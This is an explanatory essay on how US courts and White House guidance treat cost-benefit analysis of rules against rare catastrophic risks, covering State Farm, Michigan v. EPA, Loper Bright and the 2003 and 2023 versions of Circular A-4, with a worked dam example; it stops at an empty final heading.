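# Cost-Benefit Analysis of Catastrophic Tail Risks under Judicial Review

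## How courts review an agency's weighing of costs and benefits

US federal agencies make rules under powers that Congress gives them by statute. Before issuing a major rule, an agency usually has to prepare a cost-benefit analysis, which compares the rule's costs and benefits, in money where possible. People and companies that the rule harms can then sue, and a court can strike the rule down if it finds the agency's reasoning inadequate. This process is poorly suited to rules against tail risks, which are harms of low probability and very large size. The costs of such rules recur every year and can usually be estimated fairly well, but the main benefit is a slightly lower chance of a disaster that may never have happened before.

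Analysts put a number on that benefit by way of expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's size multiplied by its probability. For a single kind of disaster the sum comes down to one line:

expected benefit = reduction in probability × loss avoided

Suppose a rule would require the owner of an old dam to strengthen it, at a cost of $20 million a year. A collapse would do $10 billion of harm, and the agency's engineers think the work would cut the yearly chance of collapse from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The expected benefit is 0.003 × $10 billion, or $30 million a year, so the rule looks worthwhile. If the owner's engineers put the reduction at only 1 in 1,000, the benefit drops to $10 million a year and the rule looks wasteful. The dam's history won't show which estimate is right, because even a dam with a 5 in 1,000 chance of collapse each year has a better than three in four chance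 of standing for fifty years.

The $10 billion has to include deaths, which the agency converts to dollars using the value of a statistical life. This is the dollar value of preventing one expected death, and economists derive it from what people pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to escape a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates on its website, sets the value at $14.2 million for 2025. At that value, 500 deaths would account for $7.1 billion of the dam's $10 billion. The method goes back to the department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013), which started from $9.1 million for 2012. The increase since then reflects changes in prices and real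 incomes.

Agencies set their own figures for the value of a life, and they sometimes change them for reasons other than inflation. In February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission dropped a 2024 policy that had valued a child's life at twice an adult's, or up to about $26 million, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up statistical lives would understate the loss from a catastrophe that killed everyone, because such a catastrophe would also prevent all future lives. The method works well enough for a dam, where most of the dispute will be about the probability.

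### From statute to lawsuit

A rule starts with a statute, in which Congress either orders an agency to regulate something or gives it a general power and lets it decide when to use it. The agency then drafts the rule. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which is still in force with amendments, requires the agency to send the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) if the rule is significant. OIRA is part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

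If the rule may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, the agency must also supply a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the rule's costs and benefits. The agency must quantify both as far as feasible, do the same for reasonable alternatives, and explain why it prefers its own version. The $100 million threshold still appeared in the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), a list of pending rules from July of that year. OMB's Circular A-4 gives guidance on how to write the analysis.

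OIRA normally has 90 days to review a draft. Its staff circulate the draft to other agencies and send back questions, and OIRA can return it to the agency. Jeffrey Clark's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), written when he was acting head of OIRA, lists inadequate analysis among the grounds for a return. The agency generally may not publish until the review ends or the time allowed for it expires.

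The agency then publishes the proposal and takes public comments, usually for at least 60 days. During this period, an industry's consultants or an advocacy group's scientists submit their rival estimates for the record. The agency answers the important comments, revises the rule, takes the final version through OIRA again and publishes it, after which the lawsuits begin.

Until 2025, the order exempted independent agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, from this review. President Trump ended the exemption that February with Executive Order 14215 (Federal Register, 2025). Only the Federal Reserve's conduct of monetary policy remains exempt.

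None of this review happens unless an agency decides to start a rule. Livermore thinks that, for catastrophic risks, this matters more than any flaw in the cost-benefit calculations, because government inaction is more likely than action to make such risks worse, and a decision to do nothing gets no impact analysis. Courts do little to correct this. An interested party can petition for a rule and sue if the agency refuses, but a judge will generally not hear a complaint that the agency should have worked on a different problem. When agencies do write rules, review serves almost entirely to restrain them. Livermore proposed that OIRA lead a standing review of catastrophic risks to look for worthwhile measures that no agency had started.

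### Arbitrary-and-capricious review

A court reviewing a rule normally looks only at the record, meaning the evidence and reasoning before the agency when it decided. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the court to set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance ..." The leading account of this standard is Justice White's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), a case about seatbelts.

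In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts. It expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 percent of new cars, and drivers would be able to detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA concluded that it could no longer predict any significant rise in belt use. It did not think carmakers and buyers should have to spend about $1 billion on such a doubtful gain, so it repealed the requirement, and insurance companies sued.

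White described the court's role as narrow. Judges may not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. But the agency has to examine the relevant data and give an explanation that connects the facts it found with the choice it made. A rule will normally fail if the agency

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider,
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem,
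- gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or
- reached a result too implausible to put down to a difference of view or to expertise.

Pierce (2026) calls this a demanding version of the duty to give reasons. The two descriptions are compatible because the agency has wide freedom in what it decides but much less freedom to explain the decision poorly.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed on airbags. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but it had written nothing about that option. The Court split five to four on the belts. That part of the decision bears most directly on tail risks because it concerns what an agency may do when it does not know whether a rule will work.

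The court of appeals had used a 13-percentage-point increase in belt use as the point at which benefits would equal costs. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict even a 5-point increase. Surveys of drivers who already had automatic belts showed use more than doubling, but those drivers were not typical buyers, and their cars would not start with the belt undone. White accepted that NHTSA could discount the surveys for those reasons. He also accepted that an agency may act without direct evidence, since data often do not settle a question and the agency must still move from "the facts and probabilities on the record to a policy conclusion."

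Justice White would not accept the bare phrase "substantial uncertainty" as a reason. NHTSA had overlooked a plain difference between manual and automatic belts. A driver must fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts at least some of the time, so inertia might well have raised use among them. The agency had called the expense unreasonable because it expected negligible gains, so it had to reconsider both the costs and the benefits.

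Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought the explanation adequate, though "by no means a model." Later litigants have therefore relied heavily on a principle that won only a narrow majority. The benefit was also easier to establish than it is for most disaster rules. As White noted, nobody doubted that seatbelts save lives when people wear them, whereas the benefit itself had been in dispute in other recent cases. An agency guarding against a rare catastrophe may have to defend its estimates of the harm's size and likelihood as well as the rule's effect.

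The Court applied the same test to repealing a rule as to making one, so an agency that repeals a protection against a rare disaster has to explain what it now believes about the risk, just as the agency that wrote the protection did. Much of agencies' current work is deregulation. Executive Order 14192 requires them to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulatory one. *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results*, an approving summary by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, reports OMB's count of 646 deregulatory actions and 5 regulatory ones finished in 2025.

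The lawyers defending the repeal in court had raised several objections to airbags, such as the difficulty of fitting them in small cars. White refused to consider these objections because NHTSA had never given them as reasons itself. He was following *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), which lawyers cite for the principle that an agency's action stands or falls on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. A court will tolerate a somewhat unclear explanation if it can follow the agency's reasoning, but it will not supply a missing argument, however good. In the dam case, an agency that justified its rule with a 3-in-1,000 reduction could not argue in court that 2 in 1,000 would have been enough unless it had said so in the rule.

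### Who decides what the statute means

All this assumes that the agency had the power to regulate. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must decide whether it did before they apply *State Farm*. Under *Chevron* (1984), a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the agency's reading if it was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises et al. v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may consider the agency's view, particularly where it draws on technical knowledge, but it does not bind them.

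The decision did not change how courts review facts and policy. The Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act requires judges to defer to agencies on policymaking and factfinding, but not on questions of law. Courts also defer on forecasts, so the agency mainly decides how far the new spillway would lower the odds of collapse. A judge will decide without deference whether a statute about "unsafe" dams covers one with a 5-in-1,000 chance of failing.

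The line between the two can be hard to draw, since whether a small chance of failure makes a dam "unsafe" depends partly on what the word means and partly on facts about the dam. Congress can avoid this difficulty by letting the agency define the term. One example the Supreme Court gives is a nuclear statute that requires companies to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard," as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines it. In such cases, a court determines the limits of the agency's power and then asks whether the agency reasoned properly within them.

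### How a cost-benefit analysis comes before a court

Some statutes require the agency to weigh costs and benefits. A challenger can then argue that the agency failed to do so or did it badly, and the court decides whether the analysis meets the statute's requirements.

More often the statute has no such command but contains a word that makes cost relevant. The seatbelt law called for standards that were "reasonable, practicable and appropriate," and White said NHTSA was right to look at costs but reminded it that Congress had put safety first. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) the words that made cost relevant were "appropriate and necessary." Other statutes forbid agencies to consider cost. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001) the Court held that the Clean Air Act bars the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from considering cost when it sets national air quality standards. Even then, Clark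 explains, the agency generally still prepares an impact analysis for OIRA so that the public can see the likely consequences, but it may not base its decision on that analysis.

An agency can also make its cost-benefit analysis reviewable by relying on it. Under *Chenery*, a court judges a rule by the reasons the agency gave for it, and if the agency defended the rule by saying that its benefits exceed its costs, that comparison is one of those reasons. A serious error in the probability estimate can then lead the court to reject a rule that the agency might have defended without any estimate.

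The executive orders do not by themselves give a challenger grounds to overturn a rule. Under Section 10, the White House order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a challenger cannot win by showing that the agency ignored the order or that OIRA let a poor analysis through. However, the impact analysis goes into the record, as Livermore notes, and a challenger can quote any figure in it that contradicts the agency's explanation.

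An agency cannot safely avoid this problem by leaving the figures out. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that EPA has decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits. *State Farm* does not require an agency to put a dollar value on everything. But where the statute makes health relevant, an agency that counted the industry's costs in dollars and ignored the deaths would struggle to show that it had considered every important aspect of the problem.

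## Michigan v. EPA: cost must be weighed before deciding to regulate

In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), five Supreme Court justices rejected EPA's decision to regulate mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants because EPA had refused to consider cost when making it. EPA had estimated costs of $9.6 billion a year, against $4 million to $6 million in direct benefits that it could express in money. Most of the direct benefit it hoped for was better health that it could not price. Agencies that regulate tail risks are often in a similar position, so the case and the disputes that followed bear on how they can defend their rules.

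### The decision to regulate power plants

Congress rewrote the Clean Air Act's program for hazardous air pollutants in 1990. It left EPA little choice about whom to regulate in most industries, because the program covers any plant that emits more than 10 tons a year of one listed pollutant or 25 tons of several. But the 1990 amendments also created an acid rain program, and many people expected power plants to emit less mercury as they complied with it. Congress therefore told EPA to study the health hazards that would remain, and to regulate power plants only if it then found regulation "appropriate and necessary."

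EPA finished the study in 1998 and concluded that the acid rain program had not solved the problem and that coal plants might emit up to 30 percent more hazardous pollutants over the next decade. In 2000 it found regulation appropriate, because the emissions endangered health and equipment existed to reduce them, and necessary, because the rest of the Act would not remove the danger. EPA reaffirmed this finding in 2012, when it issued the emission limits, and maintained that it should not consider cost in making the finding.

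Once the finding brings power plants into the program, EPA must sort them into groups and set a minimum or "floor" standard for each group, based on what the best-performing 12 percent already achieve. EPA may weigh cost only when deciding whether to set a standard stricter than the floor.

EPA also prepared a regulatory impact analysis, as the White House order required. The $4 million to $6 million in that analysis covered only the IQ points lost by children whose mothers ate freshwater fish that their families had caught. EPA could not put a value on mercury's other effects or on the other toxic pollutants. But the equipment that removes toxic pollutants also reduces fine particles and sulfur dioxide. These side benefits, which included 4,200 to 11,000 fewer premature deaths a year, brought the total to between $37 billion and $90 billion a year. On these figures the rule's benefits far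 exceeded its costs, yet EPA told the Court that the analysis had "played no role" in its finding.

### Justice Scalia's opinion

Justice Scalia began with the principle from *State Farm* that an agency must consider the relevant factors. Whether cost was one of them depended on the words "appropriate and necessary." *Chevron* was still law, so EPA needed only a reasonable reading of the phrase, not the best one. EPA accepted that it could have read the phrase to include cost, and Scalia concluded that no other reading was reasonable.

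Justice Scalia relied first on the ordinary meaning of "appropriate," a broad word that naturally includes everything relevant to a decision. Nobody would call it rational, he wrote, to impose billions of dollars in costs "in return for a few dollars in health or environmental benefits." He also defined cost broadly, to include any disadvantage of a rule and not just what companies spend to comply. The government's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that, on EPA's reading, regulation would be appropriate even if the control equipment damaged people's health more than the emissions did. Scalia thought this showed the reading was wrong, since a rule that does significantly more harm than good is not appropriate.

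Scalia also read the phrase in context. Agencies had long treated cost as central to deciding whether to regulate, partly because money wasted on one problem cannot be spent on a worse one. In the same part of the Act, Congress had also ordered a study of mercury that had to cover the cost of controls. EPA had cited that study as evidence that Congress cared about environmental effects but disregarded its reference to costs, which Scalia called an interpretive gerrymander.

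EPA had four main counterarguments, and he rejected each of them:

- Other parts of the Act mention cost explicitly. Scalia replied that those parts are about cost alone, whereas "appropriate" covers cost along with other things.
- *American Trucking* had kept cost out of air quality standards. Scalia replied that Congress had told EPA to set those standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health," a much narrower test.
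- EPA could consider cost later, when it decided how strict to be. Scalia compared this to a man who decides to buy a Ferrari without thinking about the price because he will think about it when he chooses the sound system. The floor standards would apply whatever they cost.
- EPA ignores cost when it brings other industries into the program. Scalia answered that Congress had written a separate provision for power plants in order to treat them differently.

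Some of the companies and states defending the rule asked the Court to uphold it because of the side benefits in the impact analysis. Scalia refused under *Chenery*, since EPA had not based its finding on those benefits. He expressly left open whether EPA could have done so.

Scalia also let EPA decide, within reasonable limits, how to consider cost. The agency had to include compliance costs, but the Court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis "in which each advantage and disadvantage is assigned a ..." The Court therefore never held that the mercury rule cost too much. Scalia noted that costs were 1,600 to 2,400 times the quantified direct benefits, and he remarked that a rule with $5 million in benefits would not become appropriate because EPA cut its cost from $11 billion to $10 billion. But he did not say how an agency should weigh a benefit that has no dollar figure, which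 is the question that matters most for a tail risk.

Justice Thomas joined the opinion and wrote separately to attack *Chevron*. He thought deferring to agencies' readings of statutes took the power to interpret law away from judges and, in a case like this one, let an agency make policy that Congress should make.

### Justice Kagan's dissent

Justice Kagan, writing for the four dissenters, agreed that EPA could not regulate without considering cost. In her view, EPA had considered cost for more than a decade and had declined to do so only at the first of many stages. When it made its finding in 2000, it announced that it would examine "the effectiveness and costs of controls" while developing the rule.

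Turning to the later stages, she argued that the floor standards took account of cost from the start because they copied what the best plants already did, and those plants were businesses that had to make a profit. EPA's choice of groups also affected cost, since a plant only had to match others of its own kind. EPA separated coal plants from oil plants, divided the coal plants by fuel and technology, and set an easier standard for oil plants in places such as Hawaii and Guam, where operators had little control over their fuel. It let owners average emissions across the units at a site and allowed extra time where construction or labor was a problem. It considered going beyond the floor but decided against this for almost every kind of plant because the extra cost was not reasonable. Finally, it carried out a formal analysis, which found benefits of three to nine times costs.

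Kagan also argued that EPA could not have done the calculation any earlier. The cost of a limit depends on what the limit is, and in 2000 EPA had not yet sorted the plants into groups, let alone worked out what the best 12 percent in each group emitted. It had regulated more than 100 other industries by considering harm first and cost afterwards, as Congress had told it to, and nobody claimed that those rules had done more harm than good. In place of the Ferrari analogy, she offered a driver with worn brake pads, who can sensibly decide to replace them before checking prices because she knows that the danger is serious and that she will have time to shop around.

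On *Chenery*, Kagan accused the majority of ignoring a reason that EPA had in fact given. Scalia's opinion does not mention EPA's promise to examine costs later.

Scalia answered that the cleanest plants might be clean because other laws forced them to be, so their emissions would be little evidence of what was affordable. He also noted that EPA had written that it was "not appropriate" to base its groups on cost. Kagan replied that EPA had meant only that cost could not be the sole basis, and that it had used technical and geographic differences that strongly affect cost.

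Her point about timing is persuasive for 2000 but weaker for 2012. By then EPA had the limits and a full analysis, and it could have reaffirmed its finding on the ground that the benefits justified the costs, but it insisted that cost was irrelevant. If it had relied on its own figures, even as an alternative argument, the Court would have had to decide whether side benefits count.

### Benefits without a price

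The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears most challenges to national air rules, left the rule in force after the decision while EPA reconsidered. Many plants had already installed the equipment because the first compliance deadline was in April 2015. Over the next seven years, under three presidents, EPA decided three times whether regulation was justified after considering cost.

In 2016, under President Obama, EPA found that regulation was still appropriate. Under its preferred method, EPA asked whether the industry could afford the rule. It found that the $9.6 billion cost was about 3 percent of the industry's annual electricity sales and that the effect on prices was within the normal range. It weighed these findings against a description of the health hazards, including those it could not price, rather than comparing costs and benefits in dollars. As a second, independent ground,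 it offered the 2012 analysis, including side benefits.

In 2020, under President Trump, EPA reversed the finding. It first compared the costs, which it now put at $7.4 billion to $9.6 billion, with direct benefits of $4 million to $6 million. It accepted that there were other direct benefits it could not quantify but thought these were unlikely to make up the difference. It gave the side benefits almost no weight. The emission limits stayed in place.

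In 2023, under President Biden, EPA restored the finding. It considered what it called the totality of the circumstances, including the number of people exposed, the purpose of the program, and the position of groups at particular risk, such as people who eat fish they depend on catching themselves. It stressed that a harm can be serious even if economists have no good way to value it. It also found that the industry had spent billions of dollars a year less than the 2012 estimate. As an alternative ground, EPA again relied on a formal comparison of costs and benefits that counted the side benefits.

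The change in method explains more of the difference than the growth in health evidence between 2012 and 2023. In 2020 EPA first compared costs with the monetized benefits, then asked whether the unmonetized benefits could make up the shortfall, so the unmonetized benefits had to overcome a large presumption against them. In 2016 and 2023 it treated them as central. That approach avoids valuing them at close to zero, but it gives readers no way to tell when they would be too small to justify the cost. No court has decided which approach is right.

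A break-even analysis, which calculates how large an uncertain quantity must be for benefits to equal costs, would have clarified the dispute. Most of the dollar value of EPA's side benefits came from avoided deaths, valued at between $8 million and $9 million each. At that rate, the unpriced benefits of reducing toxic pollution would have had to be worth as much as preventing about 1,100 deaths a year to cover the $9.6 billion annual cost. EPA could then have asked whether the evidence on heart disease, cancer and children's development made benefits of that size plausible.

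The same method suits the dam from the previous section. Suppose the agency's engineers would not say how far the work would reduce the chance of collapse. An agency using the 2020 approach would start by comparing $20 million a year in costs with almost no benefits. But it would know that a collapse would do $10 billion of harm, so the work would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of collapse by at least 2 in 1,000. The engineers might be willing to judge whether a reduction that large was plausible, even if they would not give their own estimate.

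### Do side benefits count?

The dispute over side benefits mattered even more to the result, because side benefits made up more than 99.9 percent of the quantified total. The argument for counting them is that preventing a death from heart disease by reducing particles in the air is equally valuable whichever pollutant EPA set out to reduce. Scalia's definition of cost supports this argument. If "cost" includes any disadvantage, such as unintended damage to health, it would be odd to leave out unintended improvements. An agency that counted only the unintended harms would reject rules that do more good than harm.

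Opponents of counting fine-particle reductions as a benefit argue that Congress dealt with those particles in a different part of the Act, with its own procedures and limits. If EPA can justify a mercury rule almost entirely by the particles it removes, they say, it can use the mercury program to regulate particles and avoid those limits. Chief Justice Roberts raised this concern at oral argument. In 2020 EPA adopted a version of the argument, reasoning that Congress had asked whether the *hazardous* pollutants from power plants justified regulation.

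Both arguments have force, but the first is about whether a rule makes people better off, while the second is about what Congress allowed EPA to consider in making one particular finding. Because the second depends on the statute, it might not apply to an agency with a broader mandate. Strengthening a dam to reduce the chance of a collapse might also prevent small leaks that flood nearby farms every few years. An agency could usually estimate that additional benefit from past floods and defend it in court far more easily than the reduced chance of a collapse. If a court refused to count it, the agency would have to rest its case entirely on the disputed probability of a collapse.

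### A general duty or a ruling on one phrase

Lawyers disagree about how far *Michigan* extends beyond power plants. On the narrow reading, the Court interpreted three words of the Clean Air Act. SCOTUSblog's *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency* describes the holding as a ruling that EPA misread a particular subsection. Legal Planet's *MATS Rules Declared Invalid in Michigan v. EPA, 5-4* (2015), written on the day of the decision, likewise calls it a traditional application of *Chevron*. Scalia wrote that there are "undoubtedly settings" in which the phrase "appropriate and necessary" does not include cost.

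On the broad reading, every agency must consider cost because reasoned decision-making requires it. Scalia's remarks about established practice support this reading, but Kagan's dissent states it most clearly. She wrote that, unless Congress indicates otherwise, an agency must take costs into account "in some manner before imposing significant regulatory burdens." The majority was at least as demanding about cost, so probably no justice in 2015 would have rejected that presumption. In 2016, a federal judge relied on *Michigan* in a case unrelated to air pollution, involving the insurer MetLife.

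The Trump administration has taken the broad reading further. In *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, a memorandum of April 9, 2025, President Trump told agencies to review their existing rules against ten Supreme Court decisions and repeal the unlawful ones. The memorandum lists *Michigan* among the ten but doesn't describe it. President Trump also told agencies to skip public notice and comment where the law's "good cause" exception allows, on the view that keeping a plainly unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest. Agencies had to send OIRA a one-page explanation for each rule they identified as suspect but decided to keep.

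An accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Repeal of Regulations That Are Unlawful* (2025), describes *Michigan* as holding that an agency violates the Administrative Procedure Act if it makes rules without properly considering costs as well as benefits. The fact sheet therefore tells agencies to repeal any rule whose public benefits do not justify its costs, and any rule for which the agency never compared the two.

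The fact sheet's version goes well beyond the decision. The Court did not rule on whether the mercury rule's benefits justified its costs, and it expressly declined to require a formal cost-benefit analysis. It also reaffirmed that Congress can tell an agency to act on health alone. The fact sheet's version would make a rule against a rare disaster especially vulnerable, because an official could treat the lack of a dollar figure for the benefit as proof that nobody had done the analysis.

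EPA has since pressed cost arguments in two major proceedings, and it did not use the good-cause shortcut in either. One again concerned the mercury rule. EPA tightened some of the rule's limits in 2024, and President Trump later exempted nearly one-third of the country's coal plants from the new limits for two years. In February 2026, after the usual public comment, EPA repealed the main changes. It expects the repeal to save $69 million to $78 million a year. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026) explains that the Act requires EPA to revise these limits "as necessary," and cites *Michigan* for the point that such a broad word lets the agency weigh cost against benefit. EPA's summary of the repeal refers to executive orders on energy and deregulation but not to the April memorandum.

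EPA dropped the stricter limit on toxic metals other than mercury because it would cost far more per ton of pollution removed than EPA had accepted in comparable rules, and because little danger remained to justify the expense. In its 2020 review, EPA had put the highest lifetime cancer risk from any coal plant at 0.3 in a million, and it now believes cost deserves extra weight when the risk is below 1 in a million. It also repealed a stricter mercury limit for plants burning lignite, a low-grade coal, mainly because it doubted the plants could meet it. The original 2012 limits remain, as does the 2023 finding that regulation is appropriate and necessary, which EPA said it was not reconsidering.

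The other proceeding directly tested how far a duty to consider cost can go. In 2024 EPA lowered the national limit for fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter. Industry groups and several states sued, and EPA at first defended the rule. In November 2025, under new leadership, EPA (2025) asked the D.C. Circuit to strike the rule down, arguing that it had "unreasonably ignored costs" when it chose to review the limit earlier than the law required. EPA tried to separate the decision to act from the decision about how strict to be, much as the Court had done in *Michigan*.

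The D.C. Circuit refused in June 2026. In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), Judge Ginsburg wrote that the objections to EPA's reasoning, including the one about cost, were "either foreclosed by precedent or unsupported by the record." EPA sets soot limits under the same public-health test that ruled out considering cost in *American Trucking*. The result fits the presumption in Kagan's dissent better than the White House's version, since an agency's general duty to consider cost does not apply where Congress has chosen a test that excludes it. The Kentucky Attorney General has published a petition asking the Supreme Court to review the ruling.

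## What White House guidance says about catastrophic outcomes

*Michigan* left agencies free to choose how to weigh cost against benefits that have no price. The White House gives them detailed advice on that choice in Circular A-4, OMB's guidance on writing a regulatory impact analysis. In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 version with one more favorable to rules against catastrophes, but it restored the 2003 text in February 2025. An agency facing a disaster of unknown probability therefore works from the older guidance, which economists and lawyers have proposed several ways to supplement.

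### How the 2003 text came back

OMB issued Circular A-4 on September 17, 2003. Graham, who headed OIRA at the time, gave the starting dates as January 1, 2004, for major proposed rules and January 1, 2005, for final ones in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*. Twenty years later, OMB (2023) announced a new version after public comment and outside peer review. The law firm Sidley called it a "wholesale replacement" in *New Circular A-4* (2023). The new version applied to proposed rules from March 1, 2024, but to most final rules only from January 1, 2025.

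On January 31, 2025, in section 6(b) of *Executive Order 14192* (2025), President Trump told OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version and all its accompanying documents, and to reinstate the 2003 one. OMB did so on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15, which appears on OMB's list of memoranda. Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates the rescission to January, when the President ordered it. The 2023 text governed most final rules for only six weeks. On April 8, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) similarly restored the 1992 version of the companion circular on federal spending programs.

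As of June 24, 2026, OMB's list showed no replacement for Circular A-4. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, still thinks a revision is justified, with some caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

Executive Order 14192 also limits the cost of new rules, however well an agency analyzes them. For fiscal year 2025, agencies had to keep the total cost of their new rules, after subtracting the savings from repeals, "significantly less than zero." From 2026, OMB's director sets a cost allowance for each agency. Benefits don't count toward either limit, so the dam rule from the earlier sections would use up $20 million a year of its agency's allowance whether its expected benefit was $30 million or $300 million. The order exempts rules that a statute requires and rules on national security, homeland security and a few other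 functions, and the director can exempt more. An agency might therefore obtain an exemption for a disaster rule by showing that it serves national security.

### Uncertainty under the two texts

Under the 2003 text, an agency should estimate the probability of each outcome where the evidence allows, and report the expected value along with high and low estimates. For a rule with effects of $1 billion a year or more, OMB expects a formal numerical analysis of the uncertainty, which may use computer simulation or structured questioning of experts.

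If scientists disagree too deeply to estimate probabilities, the agency may present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. It should include any evidence that helps readers judge which is most plausible, and consider doing more research before it regulates. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, objects that OMB never explains how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. He thinks the guidance treats such cases as an afterthought. The advice about research also suits some risks better than others. A year of testing a dam's concrete could narrow the engineers' disagreement, but research on a disaster that has never happened may reveal little, and people remain exposed to the risk while the agency waits.

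The two texts differ most on attitudes to risk. In 2003 OMB told agencies to assume risk neutrality unless they explained why not. A risk-neutral agency considers a 1-in-100 chance of losing $1 billion as bad as a certain loss of $10 million. Most people are more cautious about large losses, so they will pay more for insurance than its expected payout.

The 2023 text dropped the default. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023), OMB showed agencies how to calculate certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts people would value as highly as an uncertain prospect. The calculation assumes that a dollar matters more to people as they get poorer. OMB set the exponent for this effect at 1.4, so a dollar is worth about 2.6 times as much (2 to the power 1.4) to a household whose spending has halved.

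To see the effect, take a household that spends $100,000 a year and faces a 1 percent chance of a loss. The most it would pay to escape the risk is the payment that solves this equation:

(100,000 − payment)^(−0.4) = 0.99 × 100,000^(−0.4) + 0.01 × (100,000 − loss)^(−0.4)

| Possible loss | Expected loss | Most the household would pay |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $10.07 |
| $50,000 | $500 | about $790 |
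| $90,000 | $900 | about $3,700 |

Risk aversion barely changes the value of avoiding the small loss but quadruples the value of avoiding the largest one. Its effect depends on the size of the loss compared with what the victims have. A $10 billion loss from a dam collapse is a tiny fraction of a year's spending when spread over the whole country, so adjusting for risk aversion would barely change the rule's benefit. The adjustment would change the benefit a great deal if the loss fell on uninsured households downstream, or if the disaster could make the whole country much poorer.

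The 2023 text also told agencies to prominently display their discussion and summary table of important unquantified effects. It let them count effects on people abroad in their main estimate in some cases, whereas the 2003 text focuses on US citizens and residents and has agencies report foreign effects separately. The two texts also set different discount rates, which are discussed in the next section.

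Since February 2025 an agency can no longer cite OMB's guidance as authority for starting from risk aversion, for using the figure of 1.4, or for adding foreign effects to its main total. Nor can it rely on OMB's published defense of those choices, because the order covered the accompanying documents too. But under the 2003 text it may still

- report extreme outcomes as part of a full range,
- present scenarios to which it can't attach probabilities,
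- use expert judgment to estimate a probability that history does not supply,
- carry out a break-even analysis, and
- assume risk aversion, if it gives its reasons and cites the economic research directly.

The agency has thus lost a convenient starting point more than any particular method. Its freedom to use scenarios may narrow further. *Big change on climate rules for federal agencies* (Mark, 2026) relayed a Daily Wire report that the White House would stop agencies from using worst-case climate projections as the baseline for regulation. A baseline is the future an agency expects without its rule. Even if the report is right, an agency could presumably still present a very bad outcome as one scenario among several.

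### Break-even analysis

OMB recommends break-even analysis, which it also calls threshold analysis, when a rule's unquantified effects are likely to be important. For a rule whose effect on the odds of a disaster is unknown, the formula is:

break-even reduction in probability = (cost − other benefits) ÷ loss avoided

The dam rule broke even at a reduction of 2 in 1,000. If the work would also prevent small leaks that do $5 million of damage a year, only $15 million of the $20 million annual cost remains to be justified, and the break-even reduction falls to 1.5 in 1,000.

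The agency then has to ask whether the evidence makes a reduction of that size believable. No rule can remove more risk than already exists, so if both sides' engineers put the yearly chance of collapse below 1 in 1,000, the rule would fail even if it made the dam perfectly safe. When the size of the loss is also in dispute, the agency can publish several possible losses, each paired with the risk reduction needed to break even. Leaving the leaks aside, the dam rule breaks even at a reduction of 4 in 1,000 if a collapse would do $5 billion of harm, and at 5 in 10,000 if it would do $40 billion. Readers who disagree about both numbers can then check whether the rule breaks even on their own estimates.

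The break-even calculation can mislead if the agency does it only for the rule as a whole. Suppose a stricter version of the dam rule costs $50 million a year, $30 million more than the basic version. To justify that extra cost, it would have to cut the chance of collapse by a further 3 in 1,000. But if the basic version has already cut that chance from 5 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, only 2 in 1,000 is left to remove. The stricter version could still look defensible if the agency compared its overall break-even figure of 5 in 1,000 with the original 5 in 1,000 chance of collapse.

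The Department of Homeland Security has used the method for counterterrorism rules because the damage from an attack is easier to estimate than its probability. The results become harder to interpret as the potential loss grows. A rule that costs $20 million breaks even if it reduces the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 2 in a million, and hardly anyone can judge whether a reduction that small is plausible. Some would also say that probabilities of that size are too small to act on, a dispute relevant to the benzene and particle collider cases.

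### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

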